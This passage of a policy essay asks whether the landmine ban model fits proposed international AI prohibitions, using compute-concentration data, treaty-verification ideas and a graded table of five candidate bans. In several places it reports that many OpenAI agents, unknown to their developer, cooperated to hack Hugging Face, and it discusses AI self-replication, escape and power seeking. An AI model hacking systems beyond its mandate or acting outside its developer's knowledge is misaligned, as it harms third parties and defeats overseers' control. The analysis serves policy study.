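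The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate on something their developer never intended, but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill people on a large scale. METR's investigation was also limited, at OpenAI's request, to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

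AI used in war may already have victims. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation into the American strike on the school in Minab. It found that the Pentagon's AI targeting platform had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military site. But old data could have misled human analysts too, so campaigners would find it hard to present the children as victims of AI the way they present mine survivors as victims of mines.

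Eye doctors could say exactly what a laser does to a retina, but AI experts have no comparable agreement about superintelligence. This difference weakens the early ban on blinding lasers as a precedent that defenders of the analogy can cite. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence.

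### 2. Negotiators can define it, and somebody will notice a breach

A landmine is an object, so an official can check it against the treaty's definition. Social scoring is a use of AI in which a government rates people on their general behaviour and treats some worse because of their scores. A bank might use similar software to assess loans, so an inspector would have to find out what officials did with the scores. Superintelligence is a level of capability, which nobody can detect by looking at a computer.

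Many proposed red lines concern capabilities. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2024 by a group of Chinese and Western scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and help. A model would break this rule by having the ability, even if it never used it. The statement's rule against power seeking covers a system's actions. An action is easier to prove than a capability, but the damage may be done by the time the system has acted.

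The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, much as the cluster munitions coalition had put the burden of proof on governments that wanted to keep particular weapons. But developers may not know what their systems are doing. Fortune reports that OpenAI was unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A foreign inspector with less access would probably not have detected the hacking either.

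Amir concludes that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. This is a fair objection to inspecting models, but governments could monitor the chips used to train them, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, who co-wrote that draft, describes ways to check what the chips are doing. Large training runs split the work among groups of chips, which must constantly exchange updates to the model. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between groups, so that the chips could still run finished models for customers but would be very inefficient at training a new one. Alternatively, the owner could disclose its computations and inspectors could repeat a sample of them elsewhere. Scher admits this research is at an early stage. He also thinks small data centres would be hard to find and a ban on AI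 research would be hard to verify.

A treaty can exist without verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Whether a treaty can work without verification depends on how much damage a single violation can do. The landmine negotiators could tolerate some hidden mines, but one hidden project to build superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban.

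### 3. Each member's restraint reduces the harm

The damage from mines is additive. If an army stops laying mines that would have injured 500 people, those people are spared whatever other armies do. A treaty member that clears its own land also protects its own citizens.

If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, a developer that stops prevents it only if nobody else causes it. The table compares this kind of harm with the harm from landmines, using invented figures for ten armies and ten AI developers. In each group, eight join a treaty and stop completely. The AI figures assume that each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of the others'.

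| Situation | Harm with no treaty | Harm after eight join |
|---|---|---|
| Each army causes 600 mine casualties a year | 6,000 casualties | 1,200 casualties |
| Two armies cause 1,500 casualties each, the other eight 375 each | 6,000 casualties | 3,000 casualties |
| Each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe | 65% chance | 19% chance |
| Two developers have a 40% chance each, the other eight 1% each | 67% chance | 64% chance |

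An AI treaty achieves almost nothing if the two most dangerous developers stay outside it, because the countries that stopped would suffer the catastrophe along with everyone else. Restraint by most developers would help a great deal if they were all equally dangerous. With landmines, if two of ten armies cause half of all casualties, the other eight can still prevent the rest. The real distribution is close to this, since half of the casualties recorded in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria.

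AI development resembles the last row much more than the third. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by an American research group, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent of the world total.

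Even the 18 per cent probably overstates what other governments control, because five American companies own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power and some of their chips are abroad. The training of the most advanced models is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train those models.

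Domination by another country is a danger of the same kind as loss of control. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that the first country to automate AI research could gain a lead that keeps growing. If so, a middle power that had stopped its own research would be just as exposed to domination by that country.

The best reply is that members could restrain outsiders as well as themselves, because even the United States depends on other countries for chips and equipment. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, describes this dependence as an opening for America's security partners. Amir is doubtful, pointing out that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

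Amir's example shows that China did not stop, but the controls seem to have slowed it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers have filled part of the gap. By Epoch's median estimate, they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

But the United States imposed those controls, so they are weak evidence of what middle powers could do to it. A Just Security analysis of Canada's new AI strategy concludes that middle powers have little control over the most extreme AI risk. That seems right for now, unless they are prepared to impose trade penalties.

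### 4. States can do without it

Governments have accepted bans on useful weapons when they believed they had good enough alternatives. A ban on advanced AI would require them to give up much more. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly 2 per cent of US GDP.

Supporters of a ban often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which led governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Scher acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, contrasting a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's 2025 stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares one year's sales with the value of a whole company. A year's spending by the technology companies is a fairer measure, and by that measure AI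 is still more than 20 times larger than the CFC market, even after adjusting for inflation.

The CFC makers also had other products to sell. *What does it take to ban a thing?* records that CFCs made up 3 per cent of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, and that American companies opposed a ban until DuPont developed substitutes in 1986. A company whose main product is ever more capable AI has no such substitute.

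But countries may be able to benefit from AI without superintelligence. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that in most industries, widespread use of AI often matters at least as much as a slightly more powerful model. A hospital could therefore gain a lot from existing models even if nobody trained a better one. However, RUSI is urging middle powers to compete, and it accepts that a faster model could matter in some military uses.

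Armies may also find it hard to give up AI they already use. According to JIIA, Anthropic's Claude model remained deeply embedded in targeting operations in Iran after the Pentagon banned it.

Some campaigners argue that superintelligence would have no military value because nobody could control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a reckless government might build it if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood them would want a ban for their own safety.

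If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, superintelligence is better suited to a ban than landmines are, because states would lose nothing by giving it up. But the governments concerned do not share their estimate of the danger, and the 1996 landmine study shows how hard it is to persuade armies that a weapon they believe in is not useful.

### 5. Stigma reaches companies and outside states

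President Trump presents his opposition to international regulation of AI as a matter of principle, so a treaty he has not joined is unlikely to embarrass him. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). His government also planned to press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

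China sounds more receptive. President Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Neither position commits China to a binding limit, and its preference for the UN suggests that it would not welcome a treaty written outside it.

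US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might show that campaigners have made the opposite view embarrassing to defend. But neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the night of Bessent's announcement, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to remove the word "negotiate" from the mandate on autonomous weapons.

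McNamara thinks a treaty could stigmatise dangerous AI practices as the NPT stigmatised the spread of nuclear weapons, although he expects the stigma to come under pressure because AI is much easier to copy. Governments own nuclear weapons, but most advanced AI belongs to private companies, which may be easier to influence through stigma because they have customers and staff to lose.

Some of those companies already say they want limits. Several American industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before Trump's UN speech, according to Xinhua. Competition holds them back more than indifference to criticism does. A company that fears its rivals needs a rule that also binds those rivals, and a treaty cannot provide one if the United States and China don't join.

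### 6. A partial treaty does no harm

A country that restricts its own AI industry would probably have to buy more AI from countries that do not. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere. A treaty that only some countries joined could therefore strengthen the holdouts it was meant to restrain. It could also increase the danger if only the most cautious developers stopped.

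How much member countries would lose depends on what they promise. A country with no hope of building superintelligence gives up very little by promising not to try, but it gives up a lot if it also has to limit the training of ordinary models or refuse American AI services.

A separate treaty might also make a treaty that includes the great powers less likely. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A middle-power treaty that threatened the US and China with sanctions could give both a shared reason to reject outside rules. A ban on a particular use, with no penalties for countries that don't join, would carry much less of this risk.

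Waiting is also risky. Wan and colleagues fear that armies will soon depend too heavily on autonomous weapons to accept limits. At a meeting in Ottawa, AI policy specialists privately doubted that the United States was a "good-faith actor" on AI safety and wanted middle powers to act together, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. If the specialists are right, a partial treaty would not endanger an inclusive agreement, because none is available.

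A partial treaty would also give governments a text to take up after a disaster. A campaigners' draft would carry less weight, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant only as an illustration. Officials who had negotiated a partial treaty would also already understand the disputed points.

Middle powers negotiating alone might produce the wrong text for an agreement that included both the United States and China. They would have little reason to settle how American inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre, which is probably the hardest part of such an agreement. Amir suggests a more modest role, in which middle powers could draft limits that each rival has its own reasons to accept, such as human control over lethal force. The limits would be in neutral language that neither rival has to propose to the other.

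### Grading five prohibitions

The table shows whether each premise holds for five candidate prohibitions. The grades are judgements, and they assume a treaty that the United States and China have not joined.

| Prohibition | Harm can be shown | Can be defined and breaches noticed | Each member's restraint helps | States can do without it | Stigma reaches outsiders | Partial treaty does no harm |
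|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks on people | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Partly | Partly | Only if the member has nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Autonomous self-replication | Partly | Weakly | A little | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Superintelligence | No | Partly | Very little | Disputed | Weakly | Disputed |

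Some of these premises matter more than others. Governments have banned weapons before there were many victims, and treaties with weak verification are common. But if members' restraint does not reduce the harm, a treaty that some states don't join can work only by changing what those states do.

A ban on **autonomous attacks on people** comes closest to the landmine ban. Each army that refuses to let machines choose human targets removes some of the danger, even if others do not. The main doubts are still whether anyone could prove that a drone had chosen its own target and whether countries that fear invasion would join. Those countries would, however, give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons.

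**AI control of nuclear launch** is easy to condemn, and the governments concerned mostly say they don't want it. Few leaders would want a machine to make that decision, though one who feared being killed in a surprise attack might see some use for automatic retaliation. A treaty among middle powers would add little because they have no nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states need to promise one another that they won't give AI control of launch. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

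A ban on social scoring fits the landmine model best. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, which shows how a closely related practice can ruin lives. The European Union has banned social scoring since February 2025, so a legal definition already exists. Each government that gives it up protects its own population, but this also means that a country can get most of the benefit from a domestic law. A treaty would mainly help by making such laws harder to repeal.

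**Autonomous self-replication** is harder to classify. Developers have little need for a model that copies itself onto other people's computers, so some might support a ban on that alone. The IDAIS wording also forbids a system from creating better AI systems without human approval and assistance, which is much closer to the automated research that leading developers want. A partial treaty would leave fewer places where an escape could begin, but one escape from a company outside it might still cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Negotiators can use the Hugging Face attack, a real incident, to work out what developers should test for and report.

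A ban on superintelligence fits the landmine model worst. Negotiators could limit computing power instead of defining superintelligence, but nearly all the computing that matters is in the United States and China, which would be outside the treaty. Members would give up something that most of them could not build, and they would still face the same danger. They could reduce it only by persuading or forcing the two countries to stop, and the landmine coalition never got either of them to join the landmine treaty.
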